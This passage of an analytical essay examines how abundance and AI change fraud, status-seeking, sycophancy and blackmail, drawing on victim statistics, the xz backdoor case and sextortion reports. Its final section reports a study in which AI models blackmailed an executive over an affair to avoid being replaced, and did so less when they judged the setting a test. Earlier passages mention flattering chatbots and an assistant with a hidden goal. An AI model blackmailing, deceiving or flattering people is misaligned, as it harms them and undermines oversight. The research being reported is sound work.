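For people aged 80 and over, the median loss was $1,650. Younger people who report a fraud are therefore more likely to have lost money, but older people who lose money lose more. The first column doesn't measure the risk of being cheated, because older people may be more willing to report failed attempts. Older people also lost more in complaints to the FBI, where those aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion, or about $33,000 per complaint, compared with about $19,000 for people of all ages.

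Older people's large losses probably have several causes, including failing memory and living alone, but one must be that many have savings. Some frauds work only on people with savings. In one common type, a caller who claims to be from a bank or a government agency exploits the target's fear of losing the money they already have, warning that it is in danger and offering to move it somewhere safe. According to the FTC, people aged 60 and over who each lost more than $100,000 to such impostors reported losing a total of $55 million in 2020 and $445 million in 2024.

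The Federal Reserve's yearly survey of American households uses a representative sample, so it includes fraud victims who never file an official complaint. In 2024, 21 per cent of adults said they had experienced financial fraud or a scam, most often involving a credit card. The Federal Reserve estimated that people lost $84 billion to other types of fraud, or $63 billion after recovering some of the money, several times what they reported to the FTC.

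Income is harder to study, because the FTC and the FBI publish victims' ages but not their incomes. The limited evidence suggests that victims' incomes vary with the type of fraud. A 2011 study for AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that victims of investment fraud tended to have higher incomes than other people, while victims of lottery fraud tended to have lower ones. FTC surveys have found that people with more debt than they can handle are more likely to be victims. That might be because they are desperate, because fraudsters sell fake debt relief, or because the fraud caused the debt.

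Dollar totals also don't show who suffers most. On the logarithmic curve used for bribes, a person with $1,000 who loses $500 is worse off by 0.69 units. A person with $200,000 who loses $20,000 is worse off by 0.11 units, even though the fraudster gets 40 times as much money.

### When a poor target becomes worth cheating

Fraudsters have usually had good reason to leave poor people alone, or at least not to spend much time on them. Suppose a fraudster has a probability p of success, would gain G and has to spend c on the attempt. The attempt is worthwhile if

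p × G > c

Suppose a convincing fraud takes four hours of conversation, the fraudster values their time at $10 an hour, and 2 per cent of targets pay. The fraudster could get $500 from one target and $20,000 from another. If an AI system can hold the conversation for $1, the results change as follows.

| | Target with $500 | Target with $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $10 | $400 |
| Expected profit if a person does the work for $40 | −$30 | $360 |
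| Expected profit if AI does the work for $1 | $9 | $399 |

AI increases the profit from the richer target by about a tenth and turns the loss on the poorer one into a small profit. The smallest sum worth pursuing, c/p, falls from $2,000 to $50. Even if money worries doubled the poorer target's chance of being fooled, a human fraudster would still lose $20 on average per attempt. The cost of a fraudster's time may therefore have protected people with little money more than their own caution did.

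The computer scientist Cormac Herley used similar reasoning in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012). Most readers delete an absurd email, so only the most trusting reply. This saves the fraudster from spending hours on people who will eventually see through the story. If AI conducts the conversation, fraudsters have much less need to put off sceptical people and can send more believable messages to everyone.

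AI can also raise p. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54 per cent clicked on a link in an email that an AI system had researched and written for them personally. Emails written by human experts had the same click rate, and a generic email got 12 per cent. But clicking a link is only the first step in most frauds. Criminals still have to get the money out through bank accounts that investigators can trace, so that part of c may not fall much. Banks and phone companies can also use AI to block fraud, which lowers p.

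The share of people reporting a loss to the FTC has risen, as one would expect if fraud had become more effective, but the figures don't show whether AI caused the rise. They also don't include victims' incomes, so they can't show whether fraudsters have shifted to poorer people.

### Fraud when money matters less

Abundance would affect both people in the inequality above. Fraudsters who already have plenty would benefit less from another thousand dollars, but their targets would also have more to steal. Suppose a fraudster with wealth of 1 has a one in ten chance of stealing another 1. With logarithmic utility, the expected gain is 0.069, and it stays the same if everyone becomes ten times as rich, so that the fraudster has 10 and could steal another 10. On the steeper curve, where utility is −1/W, the expected gain falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

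If the effort and the risk of punishment amount to a loss of 0.01 for the fraudster, the fraud remains worthwhile on the first curve but not on the second. If AI also does most of the work and reduces that loss to 0.001, the fraud is worthwhile on both. Whether fraud declines therefore depends on whether the value of money to potential fraudsters falls faster than the trouble of stealing it. That trouble is already falling, while general abundance has yet to arrive. An AI system that sought money to buy computing power might also never reach the point where additional money lost its value.

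Fake offers of jobs, loans and debt relief depend on people needing work or cash, so few people would fall for them if everyone's basic needs were securely met. Investment fraud might well survive, since it appeals to people who already have money and want more. In the Finnish basic income trial, recipients were just as likely as others to become victims of crime, so the trial gives no reason to expect a quick improvement.

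A secure floor would do more to limit the damage. If a fraudster can't take someone below a level F, the most the victim can lose is ln(W/F), as with threats. Whether the floor holds depends on the form in which people hold their wealth. A one-off capital grant from a government makes people more independent of it, as in the Ugandan programme, but a fraudster can take the whole sum in an afternoon. A monthly payment is much harder to steal if the recipient can't sell it, borrow against it or redirect it to another account. The safest arrangement is probably a basic income that nobody can sign away, plus some property that people are free to risk.

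Deception would still be useful for getting things other than money. A caller posing as hospital technical staff could ask a records manager for her password, and her wealth would not protect her much if she believed him. An AI assistant with a hidden goal could tell her that new software needs access to the hospital's database. Some frauds also begin with a romance or a threat to publish sexual images, so they exploit affection or fear and not only a need for money.

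Anxiety would also remain. Jiang and colleagues' assistants exploited it most when selling something faster or more expensive, which anyone can want. One assistant gave advice that would have been just as dangerous if medical care were free. It told a frightened customer with a head injury to sleep it off at home instead of going to hospital, saying that rest would help with feeling overwhelmed.

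## Status, and whether people could come to need it less

Abundance can't make status plentiful, since no technology can put everyone in the top half of a group. But scarcity alone doesn't give an influencer leverage. By Emerson's rule, a person depends on an influencer for status only as far as she cares about status and can't get it elsewhere. Both could change once nobody has to earn a living.

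### Needs with and without a limit

The economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into two classes in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever others have. They feel relative needs only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Keynes expected living standards in the leading economies to rise four- to eightfold within a century, and thought this could satisfy people's absolute needs. But he thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

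He still expected people to care much less about money. He thought society honours people for accumulating wealth because it needs them to do so, and that it can stop honouring them once that need ends. He hoped people would instead honour those who know how to enjoy life. That would change what earns status without making status any less scarce.

Income per head in Britain has since grown more than fourfold, but full-time employees still work more than twice the 15 hours a week Keynes had in mind. Skidelsky, in *How Much Is Enough*, argues that richer societies tend to become more acquisitive because relative wants grow stronger. But many people also like their work, and people give up more income for each hour off when pay is higher. People have also taken some of the gain as holidays and longer retirements, so long working hours are weak evidence that they are competing for status.

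Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) introduced the term "positional good" for something whose value depends on others having less of it. People want some of these goods, such as famous paintings, because few others have them. Other goods become less useful as more people get them. A degree helps someone get a good job when few people have one, but when many do, employers ask for a higher degree, and everyone studies longer for the same chance of being hired. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. Economic growth can't solve the problem, because it gives everyone more schooling without letting more people rank near the top.

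People who write about life after scarcity often argue that when one limit is removed, another takes its place. A restaurant that gets its ingredients free can still serve only as many meals as its cooks can make, and if robots do the cooking, only as many as it has tables. Similarly, once goods are free, the limits on status become the ones that matter. In "Business as Usual, During Alterations", a science-fiction story from 1958, a machine can copy any object, and people still trade, but in variety and novelty instead of staples. The essay *Suffering is what makes it special* gives the real example of diamonds, which laboratories can now make cheaply, though people still value natural ones more.

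This argument is right about what would stay scarce, but scarcity limits only people who still want more. A restaurant owner with enough customers, for example, may not want more tables. Some people who have saved enough to live on retire early and stop competing for promotion. They are unusual, but they show that having enough can lead a person to want less. Status would therefore make up more of what people still lack, but they might not want it more than they do now.

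### Do people want rank for its own sake?

Abundance would remove most of the reason to want status if people wanted it only for the job or house it can bring. *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, a 2015 review by Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland, examined whether people also want status for its own sake. It defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person, as distinct from wealth and power. Across many studies, people with more status had higher self-esteem and better mental and physical health. People also watched their standing closely, preferred groups that gave them more status, and reacted strongly when they risked losing it. These patterns held across cultures, ages and personalities, and the need to belong did not fully explain them.

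Anderson and colleagues concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental motive. Much of the evidence only shows that health and well-being go together with status, and happy, healthy people may find it easier to win respect. A motive can also exist everywhere and still vary in strength. Still, the review makes it unlikely that people would stop caring about esteem just because it no longer helped them pay the rent.

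Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 and others would earn $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others would earn $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their real income to earn more than others. People cared most about relative position for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holiday time.

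These were hypothetical choices, and a respondent might want a high relative income for practical reasons, such as outbidding others for a house. In a test with real pay, David Card and colleagues (2012) told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than was typical for their department and occupation became less satisfied with their jobs and more likely to say they would look for new ones, while those who earned more became no more satisfied. If people respond to rank in general this way, threatening a person's standing would influence them more than offering to raise it.

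Money can make people more satisfied with their lives for many years. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading over more than a decade. This seemed to be largely because they were more satisfied with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

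Abundance for everyone may not have the same effect as a prize for one person. A prize makes the winner richer than her neighbours, so some of her satisfaction may come from having moved ahead of them, and the survey can't separate this from the comfort of having more. But the result counts against the idea that people soon get used to any amount of money and become as dissatisfied as before, only about something else. The small effect on happiness suggests that much of what makes daily life go well can't be bought.

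### Many small rankings

There is a good case that people could satisfy their desire for status without competing on a single scale. Anderson et al. (2012) found that the respect people had in face-to-face groups, such as a student club, predicted their well-being better than income and education did. In one of their studies, business students' happiness after graduation rose or fell with their standing among the people around them. Someone admired by colleagues, bandmates or neighbours may not much mind being unknown to everyone else.

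Having many groups also makes it harder for anyone to come last. *A Social-Status Rationale for Repugnant and Protected Market Transactions* (Harless and Pancs, 2018) presents a model in which a person loses status only if somebody else has more of every good. The model suggests one reason why societies forbid trade in things such as organs, because the rich can't easily outdo everyone else in everything if money can't buy everything.

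A simple calculation shows how strong this protection could be. Suppose 1,001 people are ranked separately in several activities, and rank in one doesn't predict rank in the others. The chance that one person outranks another in all of d activities is 1 in 2^d. On average, then, 500 people outrank any given person if there is one activity, about 31 outrank her in all of them if there are five, and only about one does if there are ten.

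In practice, rankings are correlated. People with more money tend to have better health, more education and more impressive friends. People also value some rankings more than others, so the best chess player in a village may still envy a moderately successful actor. Abundance might weaken the correlation, since extra money would buy fewer things that others lacked. It might also strengthen it if a few owners of AI became so rich that they could buy a lead in most things people admire.

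Concern about status seems to vary with inequality. Richard Layte and Christopher Whelan (2014) used a survey that asked people in 31 European countries whether others looked down on them because of their job or income. In more unequal countries, people at every level of income were more likely to say yes. Countries differ in many other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that inequality caused the difference. If inequality did cause it, abundance that was shared equally would make people less anxious about status, while very unequal abundance might make them more anxious even if everyone had enough.

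People could depend less on status while still wanting it, if they could lose it in one place without losing much else. If her basic needs were guaranteed, a records manager could lose her colleagues' good opinion without also losing her home, so a threat to her standing at work would put much less at risk.

She would also need other groups to turn to, because several independent sources of esteem are safer than one, as with income. If a single company ran her professional network, her choir's website and the AI system that recommended people to each other, it could lower her standing in all three at once. And a person can start again in a new group only if her old reputation doesn't follow her there.

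Abundance would probably help by giving people time to join more groups, but hurt by reducing work, which gives many adults most of their esteem outside the family. Keynes saw this danger in the rich of his day, whom he called an "advance guard" for everyone else. He thought that most of those with an independent income but no duties or ties had failed to find a good way to live.

### Praise from an AI system

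An AI system can also make a person feel esteemed without any group. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency of AI systems to agree with, flatter or validate users too much. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People who rated chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic noticed very large differences in uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, and a moderate difference in excitement.

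*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still took the poster's side 51 per cent of the time.

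The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
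| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Each figure compares people who got the sycophantic version with people who got the critical one. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. People rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. People who were told that a reply came from an AI system trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

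The main weakness is the lack of a neutral comparison, which Cheng and colleagues left out because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more humble, rather than flattery making them more certain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare sycophantic AI with a neutral version. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. Together, the two papers suggest that honest criticism can make people more willing to apologise, and that flattery leaves their attitudes mostly unchanged.

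Flattery changes how people feel about the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who needed advice said they looked to friends and family for esteem much more than to AI. But people reported getting considerably more esteem from a sycophantic AI than from a neutral one, by 0.73 standard deviations. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best, but didn't say its advice was more useful.

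Whether this praise raises people's opinion of themselves is less clear. In three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, short political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' views more extreme and increased their certainty in them. Participants also became more likely to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. But when Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with a chatbot over three weeks, those given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves no higher against the average person than those given a neutral one. They rated themselves slightly higher against people in their lives, though this could be due to chance.

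*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the most reassuring results. The researchers gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and first asked which way each person was leaning. An ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, the final choices of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of the 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the chatbot would push the two sides further apart. A much more sycophantic version weakened the convergence but did not reverse it.

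Conlon and Schwardmann think that users learned something from the chatbot's facts and counterarguments, and allowed for its tendency to please. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning, which suggests that experience helps. But Conlon and Schwardmann also cite *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a study of 557 people who tried to discover a hidden rule, as a sign that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look only for evidence that they are right.

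There may also be a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated their satisfaction with an ordinary assistant at 4.41 and with a strictly objective one at 3.76. Their ratings of versions designed to flatter did not differ significantly from their ratings of the ordinary one. So assistants may already give most users as much approval as they want.

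Praise from AI is easy to replace, because a user whose chatbot stops praising her can open another. Emerson's rule then implies that no single provider gains much power by offering praise, unless she values that particular chatbot as a companion. But praise can also change what she is willing to do, without any threat to withdraw it. If an assistant agreed with the records manager that her employer had treated her badly and that she would be right to open the database, it could lower her reluctance (k in the bribe calculation) without paying her anything.

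No experiment has tested flattery on an act that serious. The nearest thing to evidence is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examines real conversations in which users became deluded. The chatbots credited the user with grand significance in 37.5 per cent of their messages, for example by describing an idea as worth billions. In 3.6 per cent, they claimed that other people admired the user. These are extreme cases, and they can't show how often flattery has this effect or whether it caused the delusions. But false claims that other people admire someone would be useful for influencing that person, because they appeal to the desire for real status and are hard to check for someone who lives in some isolation.

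### Where people work for esteem

Esteem is already the main reward in some communities. In *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998), the programmer Eric Raymond described the people who write open-source software, which anyone can use and change, as a gift culture. He wrote that status in such a culture is determined "not by what you control but by what you give away". He thought this culture came from abundance. Programmers had all the computing power and disk space they needed, and copying software cost nothing, so they could compete only for each other's respect.

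Later research suggests that Raymond overstated the importance of reputation. Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 open-source developers and found that the strongest motive was how creative they felt when working on a project. This finding is mildly encouraging about abundance, because someone who writes software for enjoyment depends less on what others think of her. Many of the developers were also paid, however, so open source is an imperfect example of life without money.

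Even so, a small sign of esteem can change what people do. Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt (2012) gave "barnstars", informal awards that any Wikipedia editor can give to another, to a random selection of the site's most productive contributors. The awards cost nothing and came from a stranger, but recipients then did 60 per cent more work than similar editors who didn't get one. *Social Status and Badge Design* (Immorlica, Stoddard and Syrgkanis, 2013) analyses how websites can use badges to get users to contribute more. In its model, a badge is valuable only for the status it signals, so its value depends on how many others hold it. An AI system could get a lot of unpaid work from people by choosing carefully who receives barnstars, though the awards would soon become worthless if it gave them to everyone.

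Manipulators can also get members of these communities to give up something more valuable than their time, such as control of a project. A single volunteer had for years maintained xz, a data-compression program included in most versions of the Linux operating system. In 2021 a newcomer began sending him useful improvements. Then other accounts, which were probably fake, started complaining that the project was moving too slowly and that he should let someone else take over. He replied that he was struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby, but he eventually shared control with the newcomer, who later added a hidden back door. An engineer found it in 2024 after investigating why logging in to a computer took about half a second longer than it should.

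The attackers put pressure on the volunteer through his sense of duty and his standing with the people who used his software, without bribing him or having power over his income. Raymond had written that programmers who lose interest in a project have a last duty to hand it to a competent successor, and the complaints appealed to that custom. The newcomer had also earned trust in the approved way, by giving things away. The attackers could therefore use the community's system for awarding esteem instead of having to get around it.

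A secure income might have given the volunteer more time to rest or to look for a partner he knew, but it would not have reduced the number of people asking for his attention. The attack took more than two years, which may be why few others like it have come to light. Within weeks of its discovery, though, the OpenJS Foundation reported that it had refused a similar request from strangers for control of one of its projects. AI could easily play both the helpful newcomer and the crowd of critics, on thousands of projects at once. It could also take over much of the maintenance that wears volunteers out, and check new code for back doors.

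Academics earn salaries but also compete for prestige. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent hundreds of reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Sixty-five per cent recommended rejection when they saw only the junior author's name, 48 per cent when they saw no name and 23 per cent when they saw only the laureate's. A manipulator who could borrow or fake a famous name would therefore have a considerable advantage with people whose job is to judge evidence.

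Prestige also gives people leverage in academia. In a survey by Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong (2012), about a fifth of researchers in economics, business, psychology and sociology said that a journal editor had pressed them to cite more of the journal's own articles, without naming anything their paper lacked. Editors can do this because they control publication, which researchers badly want. But publications also lead to jobs and grants, so we can't tell from the survey whether researchers would give in as often if only their standing were at stake.

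Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* (2003) imagines a society where nobody lacks food or shelter and even death is reversible. In place of money, people have Whuffie, a constantly updated score of how much others esteem them, which decides who gets the things that are still scarce. Rival groups compete for control of the rides at Disney World by winning over the public. When the hero loses his Whuffie, strangers will no longer do him even small favours.

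In a 2016 *Locus* column, "Wealth Inequality Is Even Worse in Reputation Economies", Doctorow argued that people who are already well regarded find it easy to become more so, and that this system would therefore not be the utopia some readers took it for. The Wikipedia experiment supports his argument, since editors who received a barnstar at random were about six times as likely as the others to get further awards from other people. Whuffie also breaks the condition that someone who loses status should lose little else. Once esteem buys scarce goods, anyone who can lower a person's score has the same sort of hold over her that an employer or a landlord has today.

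Nobody has counted how often people in these communities manipulate one another, so no one knows whether they do it less than people in business or politics. People have less reason to steal something anyone can copy, but the people behind the xz attack presumably wanted access to computers outside the community, owned by companies and governments with money and secrets to protect. General abundance would remove some of the motive for such attacks, but not a hostile state's motive.

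The clearest difference between a bribe and an appeal to status is how the approach looks to the target. The records manager knows something is wrong if she is offered a bribe, but she gets no such warning when people who admire how she runs her database invite her to join an advisory board and ask to see the database.

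## Reputation, blackmail and fabricated evidence

An AI that can't bribe a rich records manager or threaten her income can still threaten to publish the messages from her affair. Her wealth would not help her much, because her husband and friends would think no better of her for being rich.

Suppose exposure would lower her utility by R, and opening the database would lower it by k, which was 0.1 in the bribe calculation. If refusing makes exposure more likely by q, she gives in when

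q × R > k

This condition doesn't depend on her wealth. If R is 0.3, she gives in when q is above a third, whether her wealth is 1 or 10. If she thinks the blackmailer will probably publish the messages whatever she does, q is small and she has little reason to comply.

A blackmailer who wants money can get more of it from her as she gets richer. The most she would pay to prevent certain exposure is the sum m for which

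U(W) − U(W − m) = R

With logarithmic utility and R at 0.3, the most she would pay for silence is 26 per cent of her wealth, which is 0.26 if she has 1 and 2.6 if she has 10. On the steeper curve, she would pay up to 0.23 and 7.5 respectively. As money matters less to her, she becomes harder to bribe but more willing to pay for silence.

### Why blackmail is a crime

Blackmail has puzzled legal theorists because each part of it may be legal. A stranger who learns of a manager's affair is generally free to tell her husband, and also free to ask her for money. But asking for money in return for not telling him is usually a crime.

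Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a blackmail victim gets nothing of value from the exchange. She is better off paying than being exposed, but no better off than if the blackmailer had never existed. He made an exception for someone who gives something up by keeping quiet. For example, an author who would sell more books by including her secret could charge her roughly the income lost by leaving it out.

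James Lindgren argues in *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984) that the blackmailer bargains with something that belongs to other people. The husband has an interest in knowing about the affair, and the blackmailer uses that interest for private gain. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), a philosophy blog, finds the argument appealing but questions whether blackmailers really bargain with what belongs to others. It draws on the work of Walter Block, a libertarian who wants to legalise blackmail. Lindgren's argument also faces the difficulty that a husband has no obvious right to hear the news from a stranger.

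William Landes and Richard Posner (1975) treated blackmail as private law enforcement. Someone who catches a thief and demands money is in effect collecting a fine. If this were legal, people would hunt for offenders as long as it was profitable, and the state would lose control over the amount of punishment. The argument fits crimes better than affairs, though one could add that a society that has chosen not to punish adultery shouldn't let private individuals do it for profit.

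Levy (2007), in *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox*, argues that the law protects people from emotional injury except where something more important, such as free speech, is at stake. Free speech protects disclosing the information but not threatening to disclose it. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, thinks that in the hardest cases lawmakers mistakenly punish people for having the purpose of causing harm.

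None of these answers depends on the victim being poor. If the blackmailer wants access to a database instead of money, Landes and Posner's answer fits least well, because the victim pays nothing resembling a fine. Levy's fits best, because the threat is just as frightening whatever the blackmailer wants.

If the manager refuses, a blackmailer who publishes the messages earns nothing and may be easier for the police to find. Gordon (1993), in *Truth and Consequences*, points out that motives other than money can affect the outcome of blackmail. Spite, for example, makes a threat more believable. So does having many targets, because carrying out a few threats can frighten the others. An AI system could send thousands of threats and publish automatically when a deadline passed.

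The law gives blackmail victims limited protection in practice. Verdict's *What's Wrong with Blackmail?* (2019) explains that they tend not to go to the authorities, because they would rather meet the demands than see the secret come out.

### What a reputation is worth without an employer

So far R has included only the harm from what other people would think of the manager. If the scandal also cost her her job and her living standard fell from 3 to 1, she would lose another 1.10 on the logarithmic curve. R would then be 1.40 instead of 0.30, and she would give in once q passed 7 per cent instead of 33. A secure floor could remove most of R and still leave enough for a convincing threat to work.

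The sociologist Jackson Toby (1957) made a similar argument about crime. He proposed that people differ less in how much crime tempts them than in what they would lose by committing it, which he called their "stake in conformity". A boy who does well at school risks his future career as well as punishment, while one who is failing has little to lose.

A police experiment in Milwaukee gives some support to this idea. *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, 1992) reports on 1,200 cases of minor domestic violence in 1987 and 1988. Officers randomly either arrested suspects and held them overnight, arrested them and released them quickly, or warned them. Nearly all the suspects were men. Arrest did not reduce repeat violence overall, but Lawrence Sherman and Douglas Smith (1992) found that, among the same suspects, it deterred men with jobs and made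 unemployed men more violent. Antony Pate and Edwin Hamilton (1992) found the same pattern in Dade County, Florida.

The researchers randomised the arrests but not the jobs, so employed men may have responded differently for some other reason, such as drinking less. Arrest also backfired among unmarried men in Milwaukee. If this was because they had less to lose, then a stake in conformity includes relationships as well as wages.

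A damaged reputation can make it harder to find work. Devah Pager (2003), also in Milwaukee, sent pairs of young men with similar qualifications to apply for entry-level jobs, and had them take turns claiming a criminal record. Among white applicants, 34 per cent got a call back without a record and 17 per cent with one. Among black applicants, the figures were 14 and 5 per cent. Landlords and lenders check people's histories too. Someone with a secure home and income would have less to fear from these checks, unless the goods that remained scarce went to people with good reputations, as they do in Doctorow's novel.

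People who no longer depended on employers would therefore probably have less reputation to lose, or at least losing it would harm them less. This would make them harder to blackmail. It would also weaken one deterrent to misbehavior, so some of them might be easier to recruit. For the records manager, the protection against blackmail seems more important. Insiders often get into trouble gradually, as Bergersen did, and an influencer can threaten to expose the first small breach to get a larger one. If the records manager could live without her job, she could more easily confess to the first breach.

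### Sexual extortion

Teenagers are a useful test of how much people fear exposure when they have no career to lose. Few have a credit record or a job that matters much, yet criminals blackmail them in large numbers. In sexual extortion, or "sextortion", a blackmailer threatens to share sexual images of the victim unless the victim pays, sends more images or meets some other demand.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. Most included the victim's age:

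| Age | Reports | Average reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $2,433 |

People in their twenties reported it most often, but those over 60 lost about 21 times as much per report as those under 20. Older people have more money, and as in the calculation above, people with more money will pay more to avoid the same shame. That is a more likely explanation than older people being 21 times as afraid of exposure. A few very large losses could also be raising the average for older victims.

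Reports of sextortion involving children are increasing. NCMEC (2026), the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 the year before. Most came from technology companies, so the increase may partly reflect better detection. In Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) and the charity Childline run a helpline for children who want sexual images of themselves removed from the internet. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’* (2026) records 394 confirmed cases involving sextortion in 2025, 98 per cent of them from boys, mostly aged 14 to 17. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, from October 2026, reports that the 2026 figure had already passed the 2025 total. Childline's director thinks some of the earlier rise came from more children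 knowing about the helpline.

These numbers leave out victims who tell nobody. Thorn (2025), an American child-safety organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 and found that one in five teenagers had experienced sextortion. Offenders mostly asked boys for money, and were more likely to ask girls and LGBTQ+ young people for more images. A third of victims knew the offender offline.

The harm can be far out of proportion to the sums involved. One in seven victims in Thorn's survey had harmed themselves as a result. NCMEC knows of at least 36 teenagers who have taken their own lives since 2021 because of threats to leak explicit images, according to American Banker's *FinCEN warns of surge in financially motivated sextortion*. Yet offenders don't carry out most of their threats. ConnectSafely's *Sextortion Prevention for Teens* reports that about one victim in six said that someone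 had shared their images or information. NCMEC also warns that paying or cooperating rarely stops the blackmail. In the terms used above, q is often small, but a frightened teenager with a few minutes to decide can't know that.

Most offenders seem to want money, so abundance could remove their motive, even though their victims would be just as afraid. But it would have to reach the offenders. When Thorn and NCMEC analysed reports of financial sextortion in 2024, they traced offenders most often to Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire. If Americans and Europeans became rich while people in those countries stayed poor, the gangs would have wealthier victims and just as much reason to blackmail them.

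Prosperity would do little to discourage other offenders, who want control over their victims, and it might give them more free time. IWF's *Sexually Coerced Extortion* describes cases, mostly involving older teenage girls, in which offenders demanded more extreme images and apparently no money. Guides that these offenders share online suggest that they enjoy controlling their victims, although some also sell the images. The FBI is investigating an online group called 764 that coerces children into harming themselves on live video.

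### Blackmail without a secret

With AI image tools, a blackmailer no longer needs a real secret or the skill to make a forgery. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude image and the offender made a fake one from ordinary photographs, then used it as a threat. People who are careful about what they share can therefore still be blackmailed.

How common this is remains uncertain. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected to generative AI in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024, but 1.1 million of them came from Amazon and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Many of the others had nothing to do with blackmail. The FBI's figures suggest a much smaller role for AI, which was mentioned in only 1,764 of 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, or 2 per cent. That count may miss cases in which victims did not know that a criminal had used AI, although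 people usually know whether they ever posed for a picture.

The problem appears to be growing in Britain. Children who report an image to the IWF's helpline can indicate that they believe it is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Not all of them involved blackmail, and some children may have reported a real image as fake out of embarrassment.

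Forgery matters more to the question of abundance than you would guess from these numbers, because it changes who can be blackmailed. Someone with a secure income and nothing to hide would once have been close to immune, but a blackmailer now needs only a photograph of her and some idea of whose opinion she cares about.

### AI systems that threatened or attacked someone's reputation

In the cases so far, people used AI as a tool. Researchers at Anthropic have also tested whether AI systems would blackmail people on their own. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models a goal, such as promoting American industry, and control of a fictional company's email. Each model then found messages showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal.

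Most of the 16 models the researchers tested threatened to reveal the affair in at least some runs. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. Instructing the models not to use personal information as leverage or endanger people lowered the rate considerably, but not to zero.

The researchers designed the situation to encourage blackmail by putting the affair among a small number of emails and leaving the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail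 someone in actual use, and the researchers knew of no case in which this had happened.

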